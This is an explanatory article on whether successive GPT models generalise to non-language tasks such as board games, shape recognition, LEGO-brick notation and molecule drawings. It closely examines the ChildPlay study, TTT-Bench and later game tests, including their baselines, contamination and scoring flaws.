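# Do large language models generalise beyond language tasks? Tests across successive GPT models

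## What counts as a problem outside language, and what a GPT version is

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The best-known line of these models is GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer"), which the American company OpenAI began in 2018 and which had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. GPT models write fluent prose and answer questions about what they read, roughly as one would expect from training on text. It is less obvious that the same training should enable them to win a board game or multiply long numbers. Researchers have investigated this by giving the same test to several GPT versions in turn. One such test is ChildPlay, a set of seven simple tasks drawn in text characters.

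In such a test, for example, someone types the noughts-and-crosses position below, with dots for empty squares, and tells the model that it plays X and must name a square.

```
X O .
. X .
O . .
```

A non-language task is a problem that may arrive as text but whose difficulty lies in space, number, strategy or rules. For example, suppose a model is given a noughts-and-crosses board as a string of characters and must choose a move from five free squares. The bottom-right square completes a diagonal and wins at once, and the other four do not. To find the winning move, the model has to recover a two-dimensional pattern from the string, where the diagonal's squares are the first, fifth and ninth symbols. A model generalises when it succeeds on problems that differ in kind or form from those it was trained on.

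### How training on text could teach a game

During pretraining, the main phase of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Tokens are the chunks of characters, often words or parts of words, that the network reads and writes. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and passes the error back through the network to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The procedure does not involve a game board or reward winning.

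The text, however, contains much that is not about language, such as game records, worked sums and program code. A network predicting the next move in a game between two competent players will do better if it tracks which squares are full and where a player is about to complete a line. Training to predict text could therefore build a skill that has little to do with language. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that people convey much of their reasoning and knowledge through language, so a model can learn some of it from language even where the ability itself is not linguistic.

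The same correct move could also come from familiarity. Legal play in noughts and crosses can reach only 5,478 positions, and people have written about the best replies since the web began. A model trained on enough of this text could name the winning square without having learned anything like the rule about three in a line. The two explanations predict the same answer on the ordinary board, but different answers when the tester changes the game, for example by ruling that three in a line loses. A model that relies on familiar text will tend to keep completing the diagonal. One model can do some of each, using the rule in simple positions and familiar text elsewhere, so a test measures how far the skill extends and rarely gives a yes-or-no answer.

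### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues provide the most useful terms for distinguishing between reading a prompt and solving the problem in it. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the language itself, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though "bedroom" is next to the verb. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on capacities that are not specific to language, including formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

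They base the distinction on neuroscience. Brain scans show a network of areas that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or make sense of computer programs. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, usually after a stroke, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. This clear separation in humans does not show that language is separate from other abilities in a transformer, the network design behind GPT, since its makers set no part of it aside for language. The distinction is still useful for testing, because a model's good prose is only weak evidence that it reasons well, and losing a game of noughts and crosses is equally weak evidence that its English is poor.

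On their reading of the evidence, formal competence in English appeared at about the scale of GPT-2 and then levelled off near the human level, while functional competence stayed patchy and improved less reliably as models grew. If they are right about formal competence, any version from GPT-3.5 onwards can understand the request to place an X, and a bad move has another cause. Their judgement about functional competence dates from April 2024, before OpenAI released its first model specially trained in reasoning, so it needs to be checked again for later versions.

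### The parts of a test

Turning the board into a test takes several decisions, and each can move the score.

The encoding is the way the tester turns a board, molecule, number or grid into text. The position above could also be written as a list, "X: 1, 5; O: 2, 7", with the squares numbered from the top left. A model reads text as tokens, which can span several characters, so three dots in a row may reach it as one unit. This makes some encodings harder for the model than others, even though a person would find them equivalent.

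A zero-shot test gives the model instructions but no solved examples, while a few-shot test includes a few. The tester may set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives square 9 a probability of 60% and square 3 a probability of 40%. It chooses square 9 in 60% of tries at temperature 1, in about 69% at 0.5, and every time at 0. Above zero, one run is weak evidence, so careful testers repeat the question.

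A score is meaningful only when compared with a chance baseline, the score that random answers or random legal moves would earn. A program that picks a free square at random on the board above finds the winning move one time in five. When both sides play whole games at random, the side that starts wins about 58% of the time, so a model that starts against a random opponent and wins 58% of its games has done no better than chance.

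Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. It happens by accident even when developers check for it. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks for language models, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training set, and it dropped that benchmark from its results. The training set also contained a minority of the questions in the human exams that OpenAI used as tests. For each exam, OpenAI scored the model with and without those questions and reported the lower score.

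The harness is the software around the model that shows it the task, keeps its memory and passes on its moves. In noughts and crosses, the harness redraws the board after each turn and determines whether an illegal move forfeits the game or allows a second try. In a footnote to its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI notes that it ran one benchmark with its own harness, which changed two settings.

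### From GPT-2 to GPT-6.2

The table shows the changes relevant to testing and omits many side releases. Most of its dates from November 2023 to August 2026 come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which records changes to the company's API, the interface programmers use to access the models. Later dates come from endoflife.date, a community tracker of software lifetimes. A context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once.

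| Date | Version | What changed for tests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion parameters in its largest form; continues a text, with no training to follow instructions |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters; 2,048-token window; can pick up a task from examples in the prompt |
| Late 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Instruction training with human feedback; the model behind the first ChatGPT |
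| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Accepts images as well as text; size undisclosed |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000-token window |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Text, images and audio in one model; the smaller GPT-4o mini followed in July |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | Reasoning training; the full o1 reached the API in December with an adjustable reasoning effort |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1; o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4.1: window of about a million tokens, no reasoning step. o3 and o4-mini: newer reasoning models |
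| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fast and reasoning models behind one name; medium effort by default |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Reasoning off by default |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | A new "xhigh" effort level |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Million-token window; built-in computer use; can condense a long session to continue it |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Medium effort by default again |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | A "max" effort level; several agents can share a task |
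| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Can keep notes and search earlier context in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Better results with fewer output tokens than their predecessors |

Instruction training, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model, is one of the two changes that matter most for non-language tasks. It turned a program that continued text into one that followed instructions. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole GPT family, describes this as a shift from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what you want. If GPT-2 responded to a noughts and crosses prompt with a story about the game, it had not necessarily failed at the game, because it had not been trained to treat prompts as requests.

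The other is reasoning training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to produce models that write out long reasoning before they answer. A model without this training can still work step by step if the prompt asks, but otherwise it may commit to a square with the first token of its reply. A reasoning model can list the lines and check each one first. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this it does. Testers cannot always switch reasoning off in the newest models. According to TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the API rejects requests that set that model's effort to "none", so testers cannot compare it with GPT-4o on equal terms by switching reasoning off.

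A GPT name does not always identify a single model. "GPT-4o" covers dated snapshots from May, August and November 2024, as well as an alias that OpenAI kept pointing at whichever GPT-4o ChatGPT was then using. When OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna with GPT-5.6, 9to5Mac reported, it explained that the number marks a generation and the word a tier of capability. Sol was then the flagship, but by November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work, so successive Sol models do not hold the same position in OpenAI's range. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, put the new Sol's price at half that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

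OpenAI also retires old versions. It removed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from its API on 23 October 2026, according to endoflife.date, and is due to remove GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Researchers can no longer check published GPT-4 scores by rerunning the tests there.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The table gives no size for any model after GPT-3, because OpenAI stopped publishing sizes. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the architecture, hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Later documents are no more detailed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the training data of GPT-5.2 only as public internet material, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers supply or generate. Afridi and colleagues observe that OpenAI has shared less about the newer models while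 people have put them to more uses.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, training data or training method, which limits what comparisons between versions can establish. If GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 at a board game, outsiders cannot tell which of these made the difference or check whether the training data included the boards used in the test.

The claims have meanwhile grown more ambitious. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence. Non-language tasks bear on whether that intelligence is general.

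### Reading a rise, a plateau or a fall

The exam and benchmark scores in the GPT-4 report include all three patterns between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which makes them good practice.

A newer model may score higher because it has more of the skill, because it was trained on the material, or because it was tested differently. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% and GPT-4 scored 92.0%. However, OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's training data, and its table lists step-by-step working for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. Some of the 35-point gain surely reflects better arithmetic reasoning, but nobody can work out how much from the published figures.

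If two versions of a model get the same score, the newer one may not have improved, or the test may be unable to measure the improvement. Both versions scored 5 out of 5, the highest mark, on the Advanced Placement exam in art history. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its maximum and it no longer separates them. Both versions also scored 2 out of 5 in English literature, so there the newer version did not improve, at least as far as such a coarse scale can show. The calculus score rose from 1 to 4 between the same two versions, so the size of the gains did not simply depend on how verbal the subject was.

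Drops in score from one version to the next need the most careful interpretation. On the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, GPT-3.5 scored 36 out of 150 and GPT-4 scored 30. One correct answer is worth six points, and on the harder AMC 12 the score doubled from 30 to 60, so the drop is most likely noise. Differences in settings can produce a larger drop. GPT-5 defaults to medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.1 to none, so a tester who kept the defaults could have recorded a decline even though the model had lost no ability. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra are its best scores at any effort level, so a run on default settings may not match them.

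Some declines in performance are real. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which asks a model to judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

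## ChildPlay: seven simple tasks drawn in text characters

Three researchers at a chemistry institute in Groningen, in the Netherlands, created ChildPlay to test whether GPT models generalise to simple problems outside language. In *Show, Don't Tell* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024), they gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to see whether newer models did better.

When asked, all four models could explain the rules of the games and how to play them well. For noughts and crosses, GPT-3.5 gave the sound advice to take the centre and block the opponent's winning moves. But a model could produce such advice by repeating text from its training data, so Carvalho and colleagues made the models play. The result also mattered to them because of their own field, chemistry. In the abstract of their 2025 revision, they describe strategy and spatial reasoning as core abilities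 that any AI would need for chemistry problems.

Carvalho and colleagues modelled ChildPlay on BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks that had partly leaked into GPT-4's training data. BIG-bench has a "non-language" category, which includes chess, Sudoku and recognising pictures made of keyboard characters. *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction* (2024) lists two of these picture tasks, mnist_ascii, which uses handwritten digits, and kanji_ascii, which uses Japanese characters. Carvalho and colleagues proposed adding ChildPlay to BIG-bench, arguing that nothing in the non-language category resembled their games.

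### How the tasks work

Three of the seven tasks are board games. The model always moves first and plays against a program that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, the model receives the current board and an explanation of the game, then replies with the coordinates of its move. It loses the game if it makes an illegal move.

Noughts and crosses, which the paper calls Tic-Tac-Toe, uses the usual three-by-three board. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns, and the first to line up four of their own wins. ChildPlay's board has seven rows and seven columns, one more row than the standard board. In Battleship, each player has ships of two to five squares on a grid (five by five by default) and fires at squares on the opponent's hidden grid. The first to hit every square of the opponent's ships wins.

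In the shapes task, the harness draws a square, triangle or cross in 1s on a grid of 0s, and the model chooses from circle, rectangle, triangle and cross. Circle is never the right answer. A cross on a small grid would look like this:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Two tasks use LEGO Connect Language, a notation that Carvalho and colleagues invented so that it could not have been in the models' training data. It describes a flat structure of standard bricks, each four studs long, as a list of positions. In each pair (x, y), x is the position of the brick's left end and y is its layer. A structure is valid if no bricks overlap and every brick locks into another one above or below it. Touching side by side does not count as a connection. For example, the list (0,0), (4,0), (2,1) is valid because the third brick locks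 into both bricks below it.

```
layer 1   . . C C C C . .
layer 0   A A A A B B B B
x         0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
```

Without brick C the structure would fall into two pieces. In the validity task the model reads a list and answers "valid" or "invalid". In the construction task it has to write a valid list with a given number of bricks.

In the last task, Guess-the-SMILES, the model receives a drawing of a molecule in text characters and must return its SMILES string. SMILES is a standard way of writing a molecule as a line of text, with letters for atoms, brackets for branches and matching digits where a ring closes. For example, ethanol is CCO and acetic acid is CC(=O)O. Carvalho and colleagues published the code for the other tasks but kept this one private so that developers could not tune later models to it.

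### Models, settings and prompts

The four snapshots were gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. The paper's "GPT-4" is a preview of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, not the model OpenAI launched that March. The GPT-3.5 snapshot has the same November date, so the GPT-4 in this study is a higher-tier model than the GPT-3.5, not a later one. GPT-4o mini is newer than both, but OpenAI built it as a small model, and Carvalho and colleagues leave it out when they ask whether scores rise from version to version.

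ChildPlay ran each model zero-shot on every task, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The board-game prompts ask for the move and "nothing else", and the LEGO prompts ask for only an answer or a list. These models had no hidden reasoning step, so with these prompts the study measured how well they performed without any working-out.

### The scores

The table gives each model's best result, in percent, across the four temperatures. The two LEGO rows instead pool the results from all temperatures. The bottom row gives the overall score from the fifth version of the paper.

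| Task and measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, games won | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Noughts and crosses, games won | 53 | 77 | 92 | 61 |
| Connect Four, games won | 76 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Shapes, correct answers | 37.3 | 92.0 | 97.3 | 52.0 |
| LEGO validity, correct answers | 95.3 | 95.8 | 79.5 | 64.3 |
| LEGO construction, valid structures | 0 | 1.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
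| SMILES, correct among readable answers | 1.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Overall | 32.7 | 44.6 | 55.2 | 36.9 |

In the revised abstract, Carvalho and colleagues report steady progress from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4 to GPT-4o on four of the seven tasks. Performance got worse on Battleship and levelled off at 80% on Connect Four, while SMILES accuracy rose and then fell slightly. By elimination, the four tasks that improved steadily are noughts and crosses, shapes and the two LEGO tasks.

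The LEGO validity row does not fit that account, and it is probably wrong. It comes from an intermediate draft that describes the correct responses as "minimal" in the text but puts them at 95% in the table. It is also inconsistent with the overall scores, since the seven GPT-3.5 figures average 39 and the published score is 32.7. An average of 32.7 would require a validity score of about 51%, and the same calculation for GPT-4 gives roughly the same result. Half the test structures were valid, so both models would have done no better than chance, with GPT-4o well ahead of them. Validity would then be the fourth task with a rise, though the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would be tiny.

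The same draft also seems to swap two model names. According to its text, GPT-4o mini recognised nearly all the shapes and GPT-4o missed most of the crosses, but its table shows the reverse. The table is more reliable, since GPT-4o could hardly have the highest overall score in the fifth version if it had failed at shapes.

### How the models lost

Many of the losses came from illegal moves rather than poor strategy. In noughts and crosses, GPT-3.5 kept playing in the middle row even when the square was occupied, which forfeited the game. It drew no games at any temperature. Since about one in eight games played with random moves ends in a draw, this suggests that GPT-3.5's games seldom lasted until the board was full. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini made far fewer illegal moves, according to Carvalho and colleagues, although GPT-4o mini still lost 89% of its games at temperature 0.

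Carvalho and colleagues also counted missed wins, where the model could have completed a line but did not, and missed blocks, where it failed to stop the opponent from completing one. In Connect Four, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made both errors more often as the temperature rose, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini made them at a fairly constant rate. These counts measure strategy more directly than the win rate does, because a random opponent often fails to take advantage of a mistake. The researchers also had a person play one game of noughts and crosses against each of Claude, Gemini and Mistral. All three models missed a block and lost, though one game each is too few to draw general conclusions. GPT-2 did not play and only restated the rules when prompted.

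The appendix also gives a "probability" of illegal moves at each temperature, but the figures run from 4.7 to 8.1 for noughts and crosses and from about 3.6 to 4.0 for Battleship. These cannot be probabilities, which never exceed one. The Battleship figures cannot be percentages of all moves either, because games lasted six steps on average and nearly all ended in an illegal move, so about one move in six must have been illegal. The figures may still show the direction of change, with illegal moves becoming more common as temperature rose in noughts and crosses and less common in Connect Four.

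In Battleship, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not win a single game, but the result is hard to interpret. The draft attributes the defeats of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to illegal moves, so the games ended before anyone could judge how well the models hunted for ships. The prompt does not specify whether a player may fire twice at the same square. The model must also keep two grids apart, one for its own fleet and one for its record of shots. Carvalho and colleagues describe their games as fully observable, meaning that the player can see everything that matters, but in Battleship the enemy's ships are hidden. The lack of wins shows a real failure to follow the format and rules of this version of the game, rather than a failure of strategy.

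The Battleship records also have flaws. The game cannot end in a draw, yet GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 is recorded with 3% wins and no losses, and GPT-4 with 4% wins and 1% losses. According to the text, however, GPT-4 never won. The decline from 10% to 4% to 0% is therefore based on a few games and at least one doubtful entry.

In the LEGO construction task, GPT-3.5 produced no valid structure in 400 attempts. The draft's text reports 16 valid structures for GPT-4, but its table reports 1%, or four. GPT-4o's structures were valid 40% of the time at temperature 1.5, compared with 22.8% when pooled. The two LEGO tasks are harder than they look because the prompts never give the length of a brick. Without it, a model cannot tell whether bricks at (0,0) and (3,1) interlock, since they would if a brick is four studs long but not if it is two or three.

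The missing brick length does little to explain the failures at construction, though, because a tower with every brick directly above the last is valid whatever the length. In a side experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the full definition of the notation and asked for a three-brick tower, and both models built one correctly. When free to choose the structure, they almost never produced a valid one. This is some of the better evidence in the study that the models could not apply a new set of rules without help.

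Further side experiments showed how much the answer format can affect results. With free-form answers, GPT-4 labelled both a triangle and a circle an "arrow pointing upwards", which is a fair description of the triangle. With four options to choose from, it identified at least 92% of triangles correctly at every temperature. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a triangle of five bricks, which the notation does not allow, and neither model's response pointed out the problem.

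### What a player with no skill would score

Carvalho and colleagues measured perfect play at noughts and crosses by running minimax against their random opponent for 1,000 games. Minimax is an algorithm that examines every possible continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. It won 996 games and drew four. GPT-4o came fairly close, with 92% wins and 6% losses.

When both players move at random, the one who starts wins 58.5% of games, loses 28.8% and draws the rest. GPT-4o mini's best result was almost the same as random play, with 61% wins and 29% losses. GPT-3.5's best was worse than random, with 53% wins and 47% losses. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly beat the random baseline. The random player has an advantage, however, because its program gives it a list of legal moves, while a language model has to work out from the text which squares are free. GPT-3.5 may have learned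 something about lines of three but lost the benefit through forfeits.

Connect Four looks like a much better result for all four models, with win rates of 76 to 80%. But consider a player who names the same column on every turn and ignores everything else. This player wins on the fourth move if the opponent's first three replies all land in other columns. A random opponent avoids any given column with probability 6/7, so the chance of this is

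(6/7)³ = 216/343 ≈ 63%.

An early block does not ruin the plan, because the column holds seven discs. If the opponent's first reply lands in the column, which happens with probability 1/7, five spaces remain above it. If the second reply is the first to land there, with probability 6/7 × 1/7 = 6/49, four spaces remain. In both cases the player can start again above the block and wins if the next three replies land elsewhere. Any later or further block leaves too little room. The total chance of winning is therefore

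(6/7)³ × (1 + 1/7 + 6/49) ≈ 79.7%.

This ignores the small chance that the opponent completes a line first. In the remaining 20% of games, the player eventually chooses a full column and forfeits.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o each won 80% and lost 20%, and GPT-4o mini won 79% and lost 21%. Carvalho and colleagues noticed that the models favoured the middle column and kept choosing it even when it was full, and that a random opponent has only a one-in-seven chance of blocking. A win rate that matches stacking does not prove that the models did nothing but stack discs, but it gives no sign of greater skill. If all the models played in roughly this way, that would explain why the score did not rise after GPT-4. The opponent set the limit at 80%, and the game could have failed to detect a somewhat better player.

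The shapes task also has a low baseline. A model that always gave the same answer would get a third of the items right, because the harness showed equal numbers of squares, triangles and crosses. GPT-3.5 scored close to this, at 37%. At temperature 0 it seemed to favour "cross", getting 72% of crosses right but only 12% of triangles and 4% of squares. GPT-4o mini leaned towards "square" instead, getting nearly all squares right but at most 16% of crosses. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored far above a third.

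A simple script that combined these baselines would average about 53%, more than GPT-4's 44.6% and just short of GPT-4o's 55.2%. It would play random legal moves in noughts and crosses and Battleship, winning about half its games, and stack one column in Connect Four. It would call every shape a cross and every LEGO structure valid, build only towers, and get every molecule wrong. Building the towers depends on a programmer who understood the rules, but even with a LEGO construction score of zero the script would average 39%, still ahead of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's overall score therefore hides both near-mastery of some tasks and results on others that need no skill.

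### Best temperatures and missing molecules

The summary uses the best temperature for each task, which favours lucky runs. The percentages for board games are whole numbers, which suggests 100 games at each setting. Over 100 games of noughts and crosses, a player moving at random would typically score within about five points of 58.5%, and the best of its four runs would average around 64%. GPT-4o mini scored 61%, which is below that average.

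Choosing each model's best run also hides how much win rates changed with temperature. GPT-4o mini won 10% of its noughts and crosses games at temperature 0 and about 60% at the other three settings, while GPT-3.5 won 53% at temperature 0 and 24% or less at higher settings. In Connect Four, GPT-4 won 80% of games at 0 and 0.5 and 39% at 1.5. With every model at temperature 1, the Connect Four win rates were 75% for GPT-3.5, 70% for GPT-4 and 73% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the oldest model came first. In noughts and crosses at the same temperature, however, GPT-3.5 won 24%, GPT-4 69% and GPT-4o 85%, the same order as in the summary.

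The SMILES task gave each model 100 molecules at each temperature. Some answers were invalid, meaning the string did not describe any molecule. Carvalho and colleagues exclude these from accuracy, which they define as correct answers divided by correct plus incorrect ones. GPT-4's best result was 6 correct and 88 incorrect, or 6.4%. GPT-4o's was 5 correct and 83 incorrect, or 5.7%, so the apparent decline between the two versions is a difference of one correct answer in 100.

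Leaving out invalid answers can also give a worse performance a higher score. GPT-4o got five molecules right at both temperature 0 and temperature 1.5, but it produced one invalid string at temperature 0 and twelve at 1.5. The formula gives 5.1% for the first run and 5.7% for the second, so the summary uses the second.

For this task, the study also measures the average chemical similarity between the model's molecule and the right one, which gives partial credit for answers that accuracy counts as simply wrong. The best averages were 0.06 for GPT-3.5, 0.09 for GPT-4o mini, 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.28 for GPT-4o. Similarity rises from GPT-4 to GPT-4o while accuracy does not, although Carvalho and colleagues write that they saw no difference between the two kinds of measure at this level of performance. Some of the averages are negative, which would make sense if each invalid string counted as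 −1. On that assumption, GPT-4o's valid answers averaged between 0.27 and 0.29 at every temperature, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.15 to 0.19 for GPT-3.5. The newer models were getting more of the molecule right, though still very rarely all of it. Even unrelated molecules share some features, so scores this low don't show that a model could read the drawings reliably.

### The authors' conclusion and its limits

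Carvalho and colleagues conclude that GPT models are "mediocre at best" at simple tasks outside their training data, and they caution against claims of emergent intelligence. They accept that the models follow basic rules in conversation, but they don't accept that this amounts to reasoning. They advise people to be more critical of what these models write, especially in science, where a wrong answer can look credible.

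The large gain in the shapes task is a problem for this view. The draft attributes the gain to contamination, arguing that the better models' training data probably contained similar pictures. As evidence, it cites the same models' failure on the SMILES task, which it treats as an advanced form of shape recognition. This is weak support, because reading a molecule requires a model to identify the atoms, follow the bonds between them and write the whole structure in another notation. A model could fail at any of these steps and still recognise a square perfectly well. The draft also names GPT-4o mini as one of the models that had probably seen such pictures, although its table shows GPT-4o mini missing most of the crosses. Contamination remains possible, but the study did not test for it directly.

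The ChildPlay paper applies a strict standard for generalisation. It does not treat the high score of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles as clear progress towards general intelligence, because OpenAI had trained the model on part of the puzzle set. By the same standard, three of ChildPlay's own tasks could not have provided good evidence of generalisation. Noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Battleship are among the most familiar games in the world, and programming tutorials are full of boards drawn in keyboard characters. Since familiarity may explain a model's wins, its losses are more informative. Vonderlind (2024), in a thesis at TU Wien, avoided this problem by generating new grid games automatically, and found a large gap in performance between these and ordinary noughts and crosses. *TTT-Bench* reports that later reasoning models proficient in advanced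 mathematics often struggle with simple variants of noughts and crosses.

Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that they used only zero-shot prompts, and suggest that worked examples or step-by-step reasoning might raise the scores. They note that text characters may be a poor way to convey a board, and that single-character answers may not suit a model whose tokens usually span several characters. They also say that all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a weakness, but doubt that it did here because their games are simple and fully observable.

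The most serious of these is the lack of step-by-step reasoning, because it applies to nearly every task and OpenAI's later models routinely reason this way. The list omits the absence of a random baseline for most tasks, the choice of the best temperature and the missing brick length. The SMILES task and LEGO construction still provide the strongest support for the conclusion. In both, the models faced an unfamiliar format, could not win by luck and mostly failed. Connect Four provides almost no further evidence, and Battleship shows only that the models broke the rules.

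The paper's claim about progress changed between versions. The first version tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had no molecule task. An intermediate draft added GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Guess-the-SMILES, and its abstract reported systematic improvement only in noughts and crosses and in SMILES. In the fifth version, Carvalho and colleagues found improvement on four of the seven tasks. This version says the models gave "meaningful responses for several tasks" and no longer mentions a failure to anticipate losing moves. Its abstract still concludes, as the intermediate draft's did, that GPT models "appear more specialized than general".

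## Board games against stronger opponents

In ChildPlay, the models answered without reasoning first, and their opponent moved at random. In later tests, the models reason before they move, and they face either positions with few right answers or programs that exploit mistakes.

### Winning, blocking and forking

In 2025, researchers at the chipmaker AMD built *TTT-Bench* to test whether models that excel at competition mathematics can also handle much simpler games. Each of its 412 questions gives the rules of a game and the moves so far in words, then asks where the next player should go. About a quarter of the questions use ordinary noughts and crosses. The researchers invented the other three games so that they would not be in the models' training data. One joins two 3×3 grids along a shared column. In another, players put stickers on the corners of two adjoining cubes and win by getting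 four in one plane. The last uses a 5×5 grid of points, and a player wins by placing four stones that form a small square, upright or tilted.

A program generated the questions and answers. It listed every position that players could reach in a set number of moves, then removed those in which someone had already won or the last player to move had a fork. A fork is two separate threats to win on the next turn, and it wins because the opponent can block only one. For each remaining position, the program first searched for a move that wins at once. If there was none, it searched for a move that blocks the opponent's win, and if there was nothing to block, for a move that creates a fork.

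One question leads to the position below, where Alice plays X, Bob plays O and it is Bob's turn. The letters on the right label the squares.

```
X O X      A B C
X . .      D E F
O . .      G H I
```

Alice has no immediate threat, because Bob's stones block the lines where she has two. Bob should play H, which threatens to complete B–E–H at E and G–H–I at I. Alice can block only one of these, so Bob wins on the other. Most of the models chose E instead, on the grounds that Alice could make a fork there. She could, but E only draws, because Alice replies at H and neither player can complete a line with the two squares left.

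A model called LIMO did answer H, but its reasoning was wrong. It predicted that Alice would reply at I and Bob would then play F for a draw, so it missed Bob's win at E. The benchmark marked the answer correct because it checks only the final letter.

The table shows percentage scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. AIME is a hard American mathematics competition, and MATH 500 is a set of school competition problems.

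| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noughts and crosses | 79.6 | 88.9 |
| Two joined grids | 83.0 | 72.0 |
| Two cubes | 52.2 | 58.9 |
| Squares on a 5×5 grid | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH 500 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

With four or five squares free in the ordinary game, a random guess would be right roughly a quarter of the time, so both models had real skill. If they resembled the smaller open models, whose scores the researchers break down by type of move, their errors came mostly from not looking far enough ahead. QwQ-32B, the best of these smaller models at the ordinary game, found 98% of the winning moves, 96% of the blocks and 82% of the forks. On the joined grids it still found 96% of wins and of blocks, but only 51% of forks.

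The contrast with mathematics is weaker evidence, because an 80% score on one test is not directly comparable to 80% on another. The researchers call their games effortless for people but give no human scores. The cube game is surely not effortless, since its winning planes include those that cut diagonally through a cube, and the answer to the researchers' own example depends on one of these.

The answer key is also too strict in places. In another printed example, Alice has A and H, Bob has B and C, and it is Alice's turn.

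```
X O O      A B C
. . .      D E F
. X .      G H I
```

The answer key accepts only G and I, which create forks immediately, but D also wins. D threatens a win at G, so Bob must block there, which gives him a threat at E. Alice then blocks at E, which threatens both F and I. A model that answered D would have been marked wrong despite finding a forced win only one move slower than the fastest. This can lower scores only on the fork questions, where the models did worst.

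### Complete games against search programs

*TTT-Bench* tests only single moves, and its models date from early 2025 or before. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had newer models play complete games of noughts and crosses, Nim and Connect Four. The frontier models were GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GLM-5.2, with reasoning effort set to high wherever the provider allowed it. The models moved first in half the games.

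| Game and opponent | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, perfect player: draws in 100 games | 96 | 100 | 91 |
| Nim, perfect player: wins in 100 games | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Connect Four, random player: wins in 10 games | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Connect Four, tree search: wins in 10 games | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's own moves before losing to tree search, on average | 10.9 | 13.9 | 6.2 |

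A draw is the best possible result against a perfect player at noughts and crosses. GPT-5.4 chose a best move 98.1% of the time and made no illegal moves in 100 games. Rada and Lisý call this near-optimal, which is fair, though the model lost four games that careful play would have drawn. It also lost one game in 100 to the random player.

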